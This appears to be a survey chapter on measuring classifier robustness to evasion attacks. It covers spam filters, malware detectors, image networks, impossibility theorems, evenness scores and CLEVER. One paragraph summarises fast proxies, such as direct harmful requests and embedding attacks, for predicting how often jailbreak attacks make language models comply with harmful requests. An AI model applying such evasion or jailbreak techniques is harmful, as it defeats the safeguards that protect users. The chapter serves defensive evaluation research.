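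So if a filter's opponent can add or disguise any word, unlimited robustness is useless as a goal, and the designer has to assume a budget for the opponent's changes. But a non-constant classifier can't protect every input against even a budget of one change, because if you turn a flagged vector into an unflagged one by changing one feature at a time, some single change must flip the verdict. Robustness within a budget is therefore a matter of how many inputs have it. The argument about mixtures also no longer works, because an email whose verdict can't be changed by any five additions may become, after those five, an email whose verdict can be changed by a single deletion.

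### Data on which no classifier resists both attacks

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that with limited budgets, robustness to one kind of change can rule out robustness to another. They call two kinds of change mutually exclusive if every classifier's error rate, averaged over the two attacks, is at least one divided by the number of classes. With two classes that is 50%, no better than always giving the same answer.

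Their data have two equally likely classes, +1 and −1. Each input has one strong feature, which equals the class with probability *p* and its opposite otherwise, and *d* weak features. Each weak feature is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and mean η or −η, depending on the class, where η = α/√*d* for some constant α. If *d* is large, one weak feature gives almost no information about the class, but their sum is informative.

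The shift attack may move every feature by up to 2η, which is enough to make the weak features look as if they came from the other class but barely changes the strong one. The flip attack may change the features by at most 2 in total, which is enough to turn the strong feature from 1 into −1 but barely affects the sum of the weak ones. The shift attack is limited in its largest single change, and the flip attack in the sum of its absolute changes. The dual-norm calculation paired these two limits with opposite penalties.

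With 10,000 weak features, α = 2 and *p* = 95%, η is 0.02, and the sum of the weak features has a mean of 200 or −200 and a standard deviation of 100. Two simple classifiers then have these accuracies:

| Classifier | No attack | Shift attack (each feature by up to 0.04) | Flip attack (up to 2 in total) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sign of the strong feature | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Sign of the sum of the weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.6% |

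Tramèr and Boneh's Theorem 1 rules out a classifier that combines the two strengths. After the shift attack, a +1 input has a strong feature typical of +1 and weak features typical of −1. The same is true of a −1 input after the flip attack. The two altered inputs have the same distribution, so no classifier can tell them apart, although one should be labelled +1 and the other −1. Any classifier's accuracies against these two attacks therefore add up to exactly 100%.

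As stated, the theorem is about classifiers, not measures, so a trade-off between two kinds of robustness does not by itself rule out a single security measure. Even if no classifier can do well against both attacks, one with 45% accuracy against each may still beat one with 30% against each, and a single number can rank them correctly. Tramèr and Boneh use such a number, the error rate against an attacker who picks the more damaging of the two changes for each input. This error rate equals one minus the union accuracy.

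In the proof, a classifier's accuracies against the two particular attacks always add up to 100%, so whichever of two classifiers does better against one attack does worse against the other by the same margin. On these data, any measure that ranks classifiers correctly for one attack therefore ranks them in reverse order for the other. This is the strongest theoretical argument for separate measures, but it holds for a single artificial distribution. Tramèr and Boneh say that such distributions are much simpler than real data, and only hypothesise that real models learn statistics with similar properties. The result still influences practical work. For example, *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025), which combines 21 attacks in training, treats mutual exclusivity as a fundamental limitation.

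The theorem has a more serious weakness for spam and malware. Its proof needs an attacker who alters inputs of both classes, because it relies on a conflict between a disguised +1 and a disguised −1. That is reasonable for images, but a spammer has no reason to disguise legitimate mail. Suppose that +1 means malicious and only malicious inputs change. With the numbers in the table, a classifier that flags an input if either the strong feature or the sum of the weak ones is positive wrongly flags about 7% of legitimate inputs. It catches about 93% of malicious ones, even if the attacker can choose between the shift and the flip for each input, because each attack hides only one of the two warning signs. The impossibility result therefore no longer holds, though the ranking of the two simple classifiers in the table still reverses from one attack to the other.

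An attacker with both full budgets could hide both signs, making the altered malicious inputs look exactly like legitimate ones. So this classifier resists either attack alone but not both together, a failure that unlimited robustness rules out.

Tramèr and Boneh proved a similar theorem for small rotations and shifts of an image. They model these as an attack that can hide the strong feature among the weak ones by moving it to any of *N* positions. Averaged over this attack and the attack that shifts feature values, every classifier's error is at least 50% minus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*. For 49 positions, which corresponds to moving an image by up to three pixels in each direction, they estimated numerically that any single classifier's average error is at least about 42.5%, even though one classifier has an error below 10% against the feature-value attack and another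 has an error below 10% against the movement attack.

### Splitting one budget between two attacks

An attacker can also combine two attacks within a single budget, for example by using 60% of it on one and 40% on the other. Tramèr and Boneh proved that this gains the attacker nothing against a linear classifier if a norm limits each attack. The drop in score is then a weighted average of the drops the two attacks could cause at full strength, so it can't exceed the larger one. The spammer who got past the two-word filter did better by mixing only because they made a full addition and a full deletion, rather than half of each.

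The guarantee fails for nonlinear classifiers. Tramèr and Boneh gave the shift attack a budget of 1.5η and the flip attack a budget of 3, with α = 2, at least 200 weak features and a strong feature that is right about 97.7% of the time. They constructed a nonlinear classifier with an error of at most 35% against an attacker who picks one of the two attacks for each input. It uses only the sign of the strong feature, which limits the damage from the flip attack however far that feature is pushed. But an attacker who combines two thirds of the shift budget with one third of the flip budget can move every weak feature's mean to zero and set the strong feature to zero. The altered input then contains no information about its class, so no classifier can beat guessing.

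Even a linear classifier can label an input correctly under each of two full-strength attacks but mislabel it under a mixture of weaker versions, if one of the attacks is a rotation or a shift of the image. Tramèr and Boneh proved that such inputs exist in their data model for linear classifiers that give every feature a positive weight and the strong feature the largest.

Union accuracy measures a classifier's security against an attacker who chooses one manipulation from a list. It can overstate security against an attacker who blends several of them, so a designer who worries about blends has to include them in the action set.

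### When the attacker's costs are unknown at training time

The theorems so far assume that the designer knows the attacks. *Adversarial Examples and Metrics* (Döttling, Grosse and colleagues, 2020) constructs a classification problem that a small model can solve robustly if the designer knows the attacker's cost function before training, but not if the attacker chooses it afterwards.

A simplified version has three features. Each is the class, 0 or 1, encrypted under its own key, and a classifier needs that key to read it. The attacker's costs protect two of the features and expose the third, which the attacker can replace with an encryption of the wrong class. The keys are so long that a small model can store only one. If the designer knows which feature is exposed, the model can store the key to a protected one and never be fooled. If the attacker chooses which feature to expose after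 the model has stored its key, they expose the one it reads. A model large enough to store all three keys takes the majority of the three decrypted classes, so one wrong class doesn't change its answer.

The full construction has *n* features. If the costs are known, a model the size of one key is enough for robustness, and a model with all *n* keys is robust whatever the costs. But every efficient classifier with a model smaller than about *n*/2 keys fails under some choice of costs. The attacker finds such costs by swapping the content of one feature after another and checking whether the classifier's accuracy changes.

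The result needs standard cryptographic assumptions and keys that nobody can compress, so that a model cannot store a useful summary of a key. It also needs the limit on model size, because otherwise a learner could store all its training data and train a new classifier once it received the costs. Finally, it assumes that the cost is a metric, so turning one input into another has the same cost as turning it back. No metric can describe an attacker who can add content but not remove it, such as the one in the PDF experiment.

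Like Tramèr and Boneh's theorem, this one limits what classifiers can do, and it includes an example that bears on the choice of measure. Two small models that store different keys swap ranks when the exposed feature changes, as filters A and B did. But a single number, the worst result over all possible costs, correctly ranks the large model above both small ones. A general measure can separate a classifier that is good against all attackers from one that isn't, even where it cannot show which of two specialists to use.

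### Learning without being told the action set

Learning theorists have worked out when a learner can succeed without knowing the action set, which would seem impossible if robustness to one kind of change gave no information about robustness to other kinds. They measure the richness of a family of classifiers by its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. Linear classifiers with more features have a higher VC dimension and in general need more training examples.

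Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, gave the learner an attack program instead of a description of the action set. The program receives a classifier and an example, and either confirms that no permitted change fools the classifier or returns one that does. With a perfect attack program, the learner can become robust to any action set if the family of classifiers has a finite Littlestone dimension. This dimension is the number of mistakes that the best possible learner makes, in the worst case, when examples arrive one at a time and some classifier in the family labels them all correctly. To cover several action sets, a designer only has to run the attack program for each set in turn. The learning algorithm doesn't change, but each attack program still depends on its action set.

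Lechner, Pathak and Urner (2023), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Uncertain Perturbation Sets*, identified a case in which ordinary training examples are enough. For a given family of classifiers, they call one action set smaller than another if, whenever the first can change a classifier's verdict on an input, the second can too. Any classifier in the family that is robust to the larger set is then also robust to the smaller one. For example, the sets that allow up to five, ten and twenty additions are ordered from smallest to largest in this sense.

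Suppose the learner knows only that the true action set is somewhere on such a chain, and that some classifier in the family makes no errors under it. The learner can look for the largest set on the chain under which some classifier still fits all the training examples. That set is at least as large as the true one, so robustness to it implies robustness to the true set. Lechner and colleagues proved that a family with a finite VC dimension can always be learned this way. If no classifier in the family is error-free under the true set, the learner cannot tell from the training data how much accuracy to give up for protection against larger changes, and they found a chain on which no learner succeeds.

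Additions and deletions are not on one chain, as filters A and B showed. For two separate chains, learning from examples alone can fail even if a perfect classifier exists. In a version of an example from Lechner and colleagues, inputs lie on a line, half of them at −3 with label 1 and half at 3 with label 0. In one scenario, an attacker can move the inputs at −3 by up to 5 and those at 3 by up to 0.5, so a robust classifier must label the point 0 as 1. In the other scenario, the distances are swapped, and a robust classifier must label the same point as 0. The training data are identical in both scenarios, so any learner fails on half of the inputs in one of them. Lechner and colleagues showed that with infinitely many such pairs of distances, even a perfect attack program, queried any finite number of times, does not help.

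Here too, the problem arises because the attacker can move inputs of both classes. If only the inputs at −3 could move, the possible action sets would form a single chain, and examples would be enough.

Lechner and colleagues also handle several chains by letting the classifier abstain. The learner trains one classifier per chain and gives a label only where they all agree. Abstaining counts as a success on an input that an attacker has altered and as an error on an unaltered one. In the example, the two classifiers agree at −3 and 3 and disagree in between, where only altered inputs can be. A mail filter would train one classifier against additions and one against deletions, and hold back the messages on which they differ.

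*Robust Online Learning* (Ashkezari, 2026) considers a learner that has a finite list of possible action sets, one of which is the true one. Examples arrive one at a time, and after each prediction the learner sees the correct label and the input as it was before the attacker altered it. The method runs one learner per candidate set, predicts by majority vote and drops the learners that were wrong, starting again with all of them when none are left. If a learner that knew the true set would make at most *L* mistakes, this one makes at most (*L* + 1) × log₂ of the number of candidates. For *L* = 10 and 16 candidate sets, the bound is 44 mistakes, and doubling the list to 32 sets raises it by 11. The bound therefore grows slowly with the number of possible attackers, provided that the true one is on the list and the learner sees the original inputs.

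When a learner knows the action set and some classifier in the family is perfectly robust, the number of examples it needs grows in proportion to the VC dimension, as in ordinary learning without an attacker. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, and Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, proved this independently. Earlier bounds could grow exponentially with the VC dimension. Hanneke and Shaeiri also obtained the best possible rate, up to a constant factor, for families without a perfectly robust classifier. Neither bound depends on the action set.

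Both methods train many classifiers on random selections of the training examples and let them vote, because training a single classifier to resist all permitted changes to the examples can fail, even for families of VC dimension 1. Each classifier in the vote is trained to resist all permitted changes to its own selection. Hanneke and Shaeiri include each example in each selection with 50% probability, while Montasser draws the selections with replacement. Montasser also proved that the number of training runs must in general grow with a second dimension of the family, which can be exponentially larger than the VC dimension but equals it for linear classifiers.

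The theory's most general result uses one procedure and one bound for every action set, but each training run needs the action set as an input, and the bound covers only the error under that set. The bound also guarantees only a result close to that of the best classifier in the family. On Tramèr and Boneh's data, when both shift and flip attacks are permitted, even the best possible classifier does no better than guessing, so the procedure cannot either.

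## Correlation studies: measures computed without simulating an attack

Simulating attacks takes a lot of computation when a designer has many candidates to compare. Zhang and colleagues built a spam filter's dictionary one word at a time from 500 candidates, and at every step they trained and attacked a filter for each remaining word. Growing the dictionary to 499 words means trying about 125,000 dictionaries, with at least five filters for each under five-fold cross-validation. Attacks on nonlinear classifiers are also slower, because the gain from one change depends on the others and the attacker has to search step by step. In *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?*, Melis, Scalas and colleagues (2020) put the number of iterations needed for one full security evaluation curve of such a classifier in the hundreds of thousands.

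A measure computed from the classifier itself, such as weight evenness, could be calculated without simulating an attack and, seemingly, without choosing an action set. Researchers have tested several such measures by correlating them with the results of simulated attacks. The findings conflict, and each test on spam or malware used only one action set.

### The older evenness formula

Weight evenness goes back to Kolcz and Teo (2009), in *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness*. They reasoned that the words that best separate spam from legitimate mail in the training data get the heaviest weights, and that a spammer can guess many of those words. They advised designers to limit the heaviest weights and let lesser words count for more, even if this lowers accuracy somewhat. One of their methods trains several filters on random subsets of the words and averages the weights, so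 that a weaker word can gain weight in the filters that lack the strongest words. Spreading weight was already a familiar idea, and Globerson and Roweis had called it "very generic" when they proposed training against deletions instead.

Kolcz and Teo described the spread of the weights with a function:

F(*k*) = (sum of the *k* largest absolute weights) / (sum of all absolute weights)

Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2010), in *Multiple classifier systems for robust classifier design in adversarial environments*, condensed it into one number for a filter with *d* features:

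evenness = 2/(*d* − 1) × [*d* − (F(1) + F(2) + … + F(*d*))]

If all weights are the same size, F rises in equal steps and the evenness is 1. If one word has all the weight, F is 1 from the start and the evenness is 0. For the five-word spam filter, the sorted absolute weights are 2, 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, so F takes the values 0.36, 0.64, 0.82, 0.91 and 1. These add up to 3.73, so the evenness is 2/4 × (5 − 3.73) = 0.64.

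Biggio and colleagues tested the idea on the TREC 2007 emails, using 20,000 emails and 20,000 words to train two linear filters, an SVM and a logistic regression, and 18 ensembles of each. Each ensemble averaged 5 to 20 filters trained on different random selections of the emails (bagging) or of the words (the random subspace method). The simulated spammer could add and remove words. Bagging raised the evenness of the SVM's weights from 0.233 to between 0.252 and 0.274 and made the filter harder to evade. It also made the logistic regression filter's weights more even and the filter harder to evade. Biggio and colleagues saw "a rather clear correlation" between evenness and robustness, but they judged this by comparing the evenness values with the attack curves and did not calculate a coefficient. The exception was the random subspace method, which made the SVM's weights slightly more even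 in some settings but never made the filter more robust.

They also used both methods to set the weights of 549 SpamAssassin rules, and compared them with the default weights, which the developers had adjusted by hand. The default weights had an evenness of 0.601, against 0.2 for logistic regression and 0.147 for the SVM. As expected from their evenness, the default weights were much more robust than either learned set against an attacker who knew every weight. All three sets did about equally well against an attacker with a partly wrong idea of which rules mattered most, and the learned weights did better against one who went through the rules in random order.

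A few heavy weights are dangerous only if the attacker finds them, and an attacker who picks rules at random seldom does. Weight evenness is therefore a less general measure than it appears. Its formula has no term for the attacker, but it measures security against one who knows the weights and can switch any feature on or off equally easily.

### Two hundred spam filters

Zhang and colleagues hoped to use weight evenness in place of the hardness of evasion in their search for good dictionaries. To test this, they trained 200 linear spam filters on 200 emails each and computed both numbers for every filter. The Pearson correlation, which is 1 or −1 for a perfect linear relation and 0 for none, was almost zero. They found this surprising and suggested it might be because weight evenness uses no information about the data beyond the weights.

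The simulated spammer could again add and remove words, so the Cagliari group's explanation for the PDF anomaly, a restricted action set, cannot account for this failure. Evenness did not indicate which of Zhang and colleagues' filters was harder to evade, even against the kind of attacker it seems best suited to.

Evenness leaves out the bias, among other things. The five-word filter has a bias of −1, and a spammer needs two changes to get an email with the words "cheap", "pills" and "winner" past it. With a bias of −2.5 the spammer would need one change, and with a bias of 0, three. The evenness is 0.64 in all three cases. The bias of a filter trained on only 200 emails probably varies a good deal with the choice of emails, which would be enough to blur any effect of the weights.

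The correlation may also be weak because evenness varied little among the 200 filters, but Zhang and colleagues do not report its range. The evenness of the SpamAssassin weights, by contrast, ranged from 0.147 to 0.601. The two studies are therefore compatible if evenness can distinguish between very different ways of setting the weights but not between filters trained in similar ways. In that case, it would be little help to a designer choosing among similar filters.

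Zhang and colleagues also suggested a different measure for attackers who can only increase feature values. It came from their PDF experiment, which used a nonlinear SVM and the same 114 keyword counts as the 2016 experiment. When they took simulated attacks into account in selecting keywords, the selection favoured keywords that occur more often in malicious files than in legitimate ones. An attacker who cannot remove keywords cannot bring those counts down to legitimate levels. A designer could therefore prefer keywords with low counts in legitimate files, and could identify them from the training data without training or attacking a classifier. Zhang and colleagues left the measure for future work.

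This suggestion avoids simulating an attack but still depends on which actions the attacker can take, because they determine which features are good. If the attacker can only delete, the same reasoning favours features with low values in malicious inputs, since the attacker cannot raise them. A spam filter would therefore rely on "cheap" and "pills" against an attacker who can only add words, and on "meeting" and "invoice" against one who can only delete them.

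### Evenness of explanations

Melis and colleagues brought the data in by calculating evenness for each input instead of once per classifier. They started from methods for explaining a classifier's decision, which give every feature a relevance, positive if it points to malware and negative if it points to a harmless app. They compared three:

- Gradient is the rate at which the score changes with each feature. For a linear classifier it is simply the weights.
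- Gradient\*Input multiplies that rate by the feature's value, so with 0/1 features only those present in the app have any relevance.
- Integrated Gradients adds up the gradient along a straight path from an empty app to the real one. For a linear classifier this gives the same result as Gradient\*Input.

They then applied both evenness formulas, the cumulative one and the ratio from the 2016 experiment, to the relevance values instead of the weights.

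The apps came from two collections, both described by the 0/1 features of the Drebin detector. The Drebin collection has 121,329 harmless and 5,615 malicious apps from 2010 to 2012, and the Tesseract collection has 116,993 and 12,735 from 2014 to 2016. The classifiers were a standard linear SVM, the secured SVM with limits on its weights that the Cagliari group had designed for Drebin, logistic regression, ridge regression and a nonlinear SVM. Melis and colleagues attacked 1,000 malicious apps with full knowledge of each classifier, and summarised the outcome in what they call the adversarial robustness metric:

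R = average over budgets ε of [(1/*n*) × Σ exp(−ℓ)]

The sum runs over the *n* attacked apps, and ℓ is the classifier's loss on an app after the attacker has added ε features. An app that the classifier still confidently flags has a loss near 0 and contributes almost 1, while an app with a loss of 3 contributes only 0.05. If each app contributed 1 when caught and 0 when missed, R would be the detection rate averaged over budgets, which is the average height of the security evaluation curve. R is a smoothed version of that average.

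The table gives the correlation across apps between R and the cumulative evenness of Integrated Gradients. Spearman's coefficient is the correlation between the apps' ranks on the two measures.

| Classifier | Drebin: Pearson | Drebin: Spearman | Tesseract: Pearson | Tesseract: Spearman |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Ridge regression | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
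| Linear SVM | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Secured linear SVM | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Nonlinear SVM | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.79 |

Gradient\*Input gave the same coefficients for the four linear classifiers and a similarly strong correlation for the nonlinear one. The correlation was weaker on the newer apps for every classifier, and it nearly vanished for ridge regression, with coefficients of 0.10 or less under the ratio formula. The plain gradient did badly for the nonlinear SVM. The Pearson correlation between its evenness and R was 0.04 on Drebin and −0.78 on Tesseract, so a more even gradient went with weaker security on the newer apps. No correlation could be calculated for the linear classifiers, because each has the same gradient, and hence the same evenness, for every app.

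That last result limits what the study can show about the older measure. The evenness of a linear classifier's gradient is essentially the evenness of its weights, which is the same for every app, so a comparison of apps within one classifier cannot test it. A high coefficient in the table means that, within a given classifier, apps with more even explanations are harder to disguise, but it does not show a designer which classifier to use.

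Melis and colleagues also compared each classifier's average evenness with its mean detection rate over budgets of 1 to 50 added features. They again found a significant correlation for Gradient\*Input and Integrated Gradients. But they tested only five algorithms, and one of them, the secured SVM, may account for much of the correlation because the limits on its weights make it both more even and harder to evade.

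Two apps that they describe in detail show how evenness can mislead. Against the secured SVM, an app from the FakeInstaller malware family had a cumulative evenness of 73% and evaded detection with 31 added features. An app from the Plankton family had a lower evenness, 63%, but needed 39 added features. Judging from the published relevance figures, the FakeInstaller app had about 43 features to begin with and the Plankton app about 204. Evenness is an average over the features present, so it doesn't reflect how much more evidence the Plankton app gave the classifier.

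Every attack in the study only added features, because removing them can break an app. Gradient\*Input and Integrated Gradients give no relevance to absent features, which are the only ones such an attacker can change, so it is not obvious why they would predict anything about additions. Drebin has more than a million features, and any one app lacks nearly all of them, so almost the same useful additions are available for every app. Within one linear classifier, the number of additions needed to evade it therefore depends almost entirely on the app's score. Explanation evenness presumably correlates with security there because it tends to rise with the score. The score would probably predict security better, and the classifier already computes it.

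Melis and colleagues do not make clear which apps they explained. In one place they describe them as malware drawn from the test set, and in another as malware they had already manipulated. If they used manipulated apps, the added features would count towards the evenness, but the measure would then require a simulated attack.

Melis and colleagues did not test deletions, but there is more reason to expect a link there. An attacker limited to deletions removes features that are present and have positive relevance. If one of these has most of the positive relevance, deleting it alone causes most of the drop in score that deletions can achieve. For the invented filters A and B, explanation evenness is the same as evenness over the positive weights, so it ranks them correctly for deletions and wrongly for additions. The correlation on real apps might well be higher for deletions than for additions,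 but a measure that misranks two such simple filters for additions can't be trusted for both. Melis and colleagues limit their claim to attacks that change a few 0/1 features, and leave other constraints on the attacker to future work.

### "Attack-independent" scores for neural networks

Researchers who study image classifiers had another reason to avoid simulated attacks. Finding the exact smallest change that fools a neural network is usually too hard, so the result depends on how good the attack program is. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) points out that public libraries often contain attacks that nobody has checked against the original code, and that comparisons often give different attacks unequal amounts of computation. It also warns that a classifier that withstands a weak attack may be fooled by a stronger one.

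*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduces CLEVER, a score meant to be comprehensive and independent of any attack program. CLEVER estimates how far an input can move before the classifier's decision could change. The margin is the difference between the scores of the predicted class and a rival class. If it can shrink by at most *L* per unit of change in the input, no change smaller than margin/*L* can close it. For a neural network, *L* varies from place to place, so CLEVER estimates its largest value near the input. It draws 500 batches of 1,024 random points within a radius *R* of the input, records the margin's steepest slope in each batch, and fits a distribution with an upper limit to these slopes. The estimated limit serves as *L*.

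CLEVER needs no attack, but its inputs include a norm and the radius *R*. It measures the slope in the dual of the chosen norm. A linear classifier has the same slope everywhere, so CLEVER reduces to the classifier's score divided by the dual norm of the weights. The result depends on the norm. With weights of 3 and 4 and a score of 10, CLEVER gives 2.5 for the sum of absolute changes, 2 for Euclidean distance and 1.43 for the largest single change. Under every norm, it also assumes that the attacker can raise or lower any feature, but a spammer limited to additions cannot lower any. Filters A and B have equal classifier scores and weights of equal size, so CLEVER gives them the same result under every norm.

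Weng and colleagues reported that CLEVER agreed well with the distances that two strong attacks needed. Their averages over 100 test images support this less well for two networks, one with a single hidden layer and one with seven layers. For each kind of change, the table gives the distance that the more successful attack needed, so a higher number in an attack column means the network was harder to fool.

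| Images and network | Euclidean: CLEVER | Euclidean: attack | Largest change: CLEVER | Largest change: attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits, one hidden layer | 0.819 | 1.113 | 0.041 | 0.178 |
| Digits, seven layers | 0.721 | 1.500 | 0.057 | 0.288 |
| Photographs, one hidden layer | 0.219 | 0.253 | 0.005 | 0.016 |
| Photographs, seven layers | 0.072 | 0.195 | 0.002 | 0.018 |

On the digits, the seven-layer network was harder to attack under both norms, but CLEVER ranked it second for Euclidean distance. On the photographs, the single-layer network was harder to attack for Euclidean distance and slightly easier for the largest change, but CLEVER ranked it first for both. CLEVER ranked the pair correctly in two cases out of four. This is weak evidence against CLEVER, because the attack distances are only upper limits on the true ones and a gap of 0.002 is small. Still, a score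 must get such comparisons right for designers to choose classifiers by it.

A lower bound should also never exceed the distance that an actual attack needed. For Inception-v3, a large image classifier, CLEVER exceeded it on up to 25% of the test images under Euclidean distance.

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that CLEVER estimates a bound but does not guarantee one. In his example, a staircase function rounds each pixel to one of 255 levels before it reaches an ordinary, easily fooled network. The network behaves almost as before, but its output is now flat between the steps, so CLEVER's random points almost never land where there is a slope. The resulting CLEVER score wrongly indicates that the network is extremely robust. Rounding in computer arithmetic can unintentionally have a similar effect, and Goodfellow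 stressed that CLEVER gives no warning when this happens.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, where they computed the slopes as if the staircase left the image unchanged. They tested this on an ImageNet classifier with two such defences, reducing the colour depth to three bits and compressing the images. The defences no longer raised the score, which for the easiest target class fell from 0.142 to 0.102 and 0.115 respectively. The remedy works for a designer who knows about the staircase, which is the use Weng and colleagues intended, but it doesn't help with the unnoticed failures that worried Goodfellow. Neither side discussed whether one norm is enough. Weng and colleagues also proposed a second score that takes the classifier's curvature into account, but computed it only for Euclidean distance.

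Later scores avoid some of these problems, but researchers still tend to rely on a particular choice of attacker when they check or adjust the score. *GF-Score* (2026) builds on the GREAT Score (2024), which uses a generative model to estimate a guaranteed level of robustness over a whole distribution of inputs. It uses only the classifier's outputs, so the staircase trick can't mislead it by hiding gradients. The evidence for it is a strong rank correlation with RobustBench, a public leaderboard. RobustBench fixes a norm and a budget for each of its attack rankings, so the correlation shows how well the score predicts those attacks but not how well it predicts others. *GF-Score* splits the score by class, which reveals weak classes that the average hides, but it does not split the score by attack.

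*Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (2026) proposes a score called Structural Gradient Alignment, computed from a classifier's gradients on a few unlabelled public inputs. It requires no information about the attacker. The paper offers three practical ways to choose the score's settings. The first uses only the spread of the resulting scores. The second picks the settings that best reproduce a known robustness ranking of other classifiers, and the third uses a few reference classifiers whose robustness order is known. Someone must first establish that ranking or order, normally with attacks under a stated norm. A ranking based on additions would probably lead to settings that suit additions.

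The most encouraging correlation for a general measure comes from a study that still ran attacks, but chose ones that needed little computation. *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2025) used them to predict how often a large, compute-intensive set of attacks would get a language model to comply with harmful requests. The quick tests included making the harmful request directly and altering the numerical representation of the prompt instead of its words. The predictions had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 and a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with the results of the full set, and took about a thousandth of the computation. Direct requests rarely succeeded, but they still helped predict which models would comply under the stronger attacks. Resistance to one manipulation was thus a good guide to resistance to a mixture of others. But a correlation with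 the mixture can hide a model that withstands most of the attacks and fails badly against one of them.

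## Attack experiments: the same classifiers under different permitted changes

A more direct test is to train several classifiers once and attack them repeatedly, changing only what the attacker may do or what each change costs. If one number can measure security, the classifiers should rank in roughly the same order every time. In such experiments, ordinary classifiers have often kept their order, but the order has reversed for very sparse classifiers and for classifiers hardened against one particular attack.

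### Additions and removals in Android apps

Demontis and colleagues came close to this design in their Android study. They trained linear classifiers on the Drebin collection and attacked each one under two sets of permitted changes. The attacker could add any feature to a malicious app in the first, and could also remove features that come from the app's code in the second.

Neither attacker could remove features that come from the manifest, such as permissions, because the app needs them to work. The manifest supplied about 3,000 of the 10,000 features. In the code, an attacker can sometimes hide a network address or a system call, but doing so may add suspicious features, and Android closes an app if a careless change breaks it.

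The group compared the standard SVM with two classifiers meant to be harder to evade. One averaged 50 SVMs, each trained on a random 80% of the apps and half of the features. The other was Sec-SVM, which limits the weight of each feature. Its training method allows different limits for every feature, but the group used one upper and one lower limit for all 10,000, choosing each from three absolute values (0.1, 0.5 and 1). Permissions therefore had the same upper limit as code features, even though attackers can remove only the code features.

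Against an attacker who knew all the weights, the standard SVM's detection rate at 1% false positives fell to 60% after two changed features, and Sec-SVM's fell to 60% after fifteen. The group describes this as an improvement of about ten times, though the ratio is 7.5. The attacker who could both add and remove features also went about it differently for each classifier:

| Classifier | Largest absolute weight (average) | Five most frequent changes |
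| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard SVM | 2.5 | All additions |
| Average of 50 SVMs | 1 | All additions |
| Sec-SVM | 0.5 | All removals |

The standard SVM gave large negative weights to some features that malware almost never has. One was a permission that only 0.05% of malicious apps request, so nearly every attacker could lower the score by adding it. Sec-SVM gave features typical of malware a larger absolute weight than features typical of harmless apps. Since its largest weight was about 0.5, its lower limit was presumably −0.1. If so, an addition could lower the score by at most 0.1 and a removal by up to 0.5, so the attacker removed whatever features the app's code allowed. The most frequent removal was a system call that 46% of malicious apps contain. Tuning probably produced these limits because an attacker can add features to any app but can only remove those the app already has.

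Allowing removals as well as additions never makes evasion harder, so the detection curve for additions alone must lie on or above the curve for both. Banning removals should matter little for the standard SVM, because the best changes against it are additions. The most useful changes against Sec-SVM are removals, so its lead should be wider when only additions are allowed. Demontis and colleagues plotted both attacks but summarized them with one statement, that Sec-SVM lost detection more slowly than the other classifiers. They do not say which attack the figures of two and fifteen come from, and they mention no case in which Sec-SVM lost its lead.

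This is evidence for a general measure, since Sec-SVM also had the most even weights. But it is an easy case because the two SVMs' E values were far apart. One feature had 0.25% of the standard SVM's total absolute weight, so with 10,000 features, that SVM's E was at most about 4%. The corresponding share for Sec-SVM was 0.04%, which allows an E of up to 25%. The E values of the two PDF classifiers behind the 2016 anomaly were much closer, at 47% and 29%.

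The group also trained a Sec-SVM on manifest features alone, to see whether a classifier whose features an attacker cannot remove would be more secure. It caught significantly less malware than the others even without an attack. In another test, the attacker ignored the weights and made malicious apps resemble harmless ones feature by feature. This took more changes, but after many of them the feature vectors of the two classes nearly matched, although every original manifest feature remained. No classifier that uses these features can do well at that point.

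### The same measure for spam and PDF files

Zhang and colleagues measured the hardness of evasion for two attackers, a spammer who could insert and disguise words and a PDF attacker who could only add keywords. Their search for the smallest change that evades the classifier differed only in that the PDF attacker could not decrease any feature value.

On spam, selecting features to make the classifier both accurate and hard to evade gave a significantly higher detection rate at every attack budget than selecting for accuracy alone. On PDF files it also did better on average, but the results varied far more from run to run. Against an attacker with full knowledge, few of the differences were statistically significant.

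These results do not show that additions are harder to defend against. The spam filters were linear and trained on 2,500 emails, while the PDF detectors were nonlinear and trained on only 500 files. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these two differences caused the variation. As in the 2016 experiment, nobody repeated the PDF attack with removals allowed.

### Four ways to measure the size of a change

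A researcher can also leave the attacker free to change any feature in either direction and vary how the cost depends on the size of the changes. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, did this with seven classifiers that told handwritten 2s from 6s. They took 100 test images that all the classifiers labelled correctly, and looked for the smallest change that would flip each decision under four distances:

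- the number of changed pixels,
- the sum of the absolute changes,
- the Euclidean distance,
- the largest change to any one pixel.

Two of the classifiers were tree ensembles, which add up the outputs of many decision trees. Without an attack, both had very low error rates, 0.20% and 0.25%, but they were the easiest to evade under all four distances. A nonlinear SVM appeared to be the hardest to evade, followed by a neural network and an ensemble of linear classifiers, which were about equally hard. A linear classifier with the 1-norm penalty was easier to evade than one with the squared penalty. Kantchelian and colleagues attribute this to large weights on a few pixels, which is also the reasoning behind weight evenness.

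The weakest classifiers were the same whichever distance the attacker had to minimise. The top of the ranking is less certain, because the results for the neural network and the nonlinear SVM came from search methods that may have missed smaller changes. For the tree ensembles and the three classifiers built from linear functions, a solver found the exact minimum.

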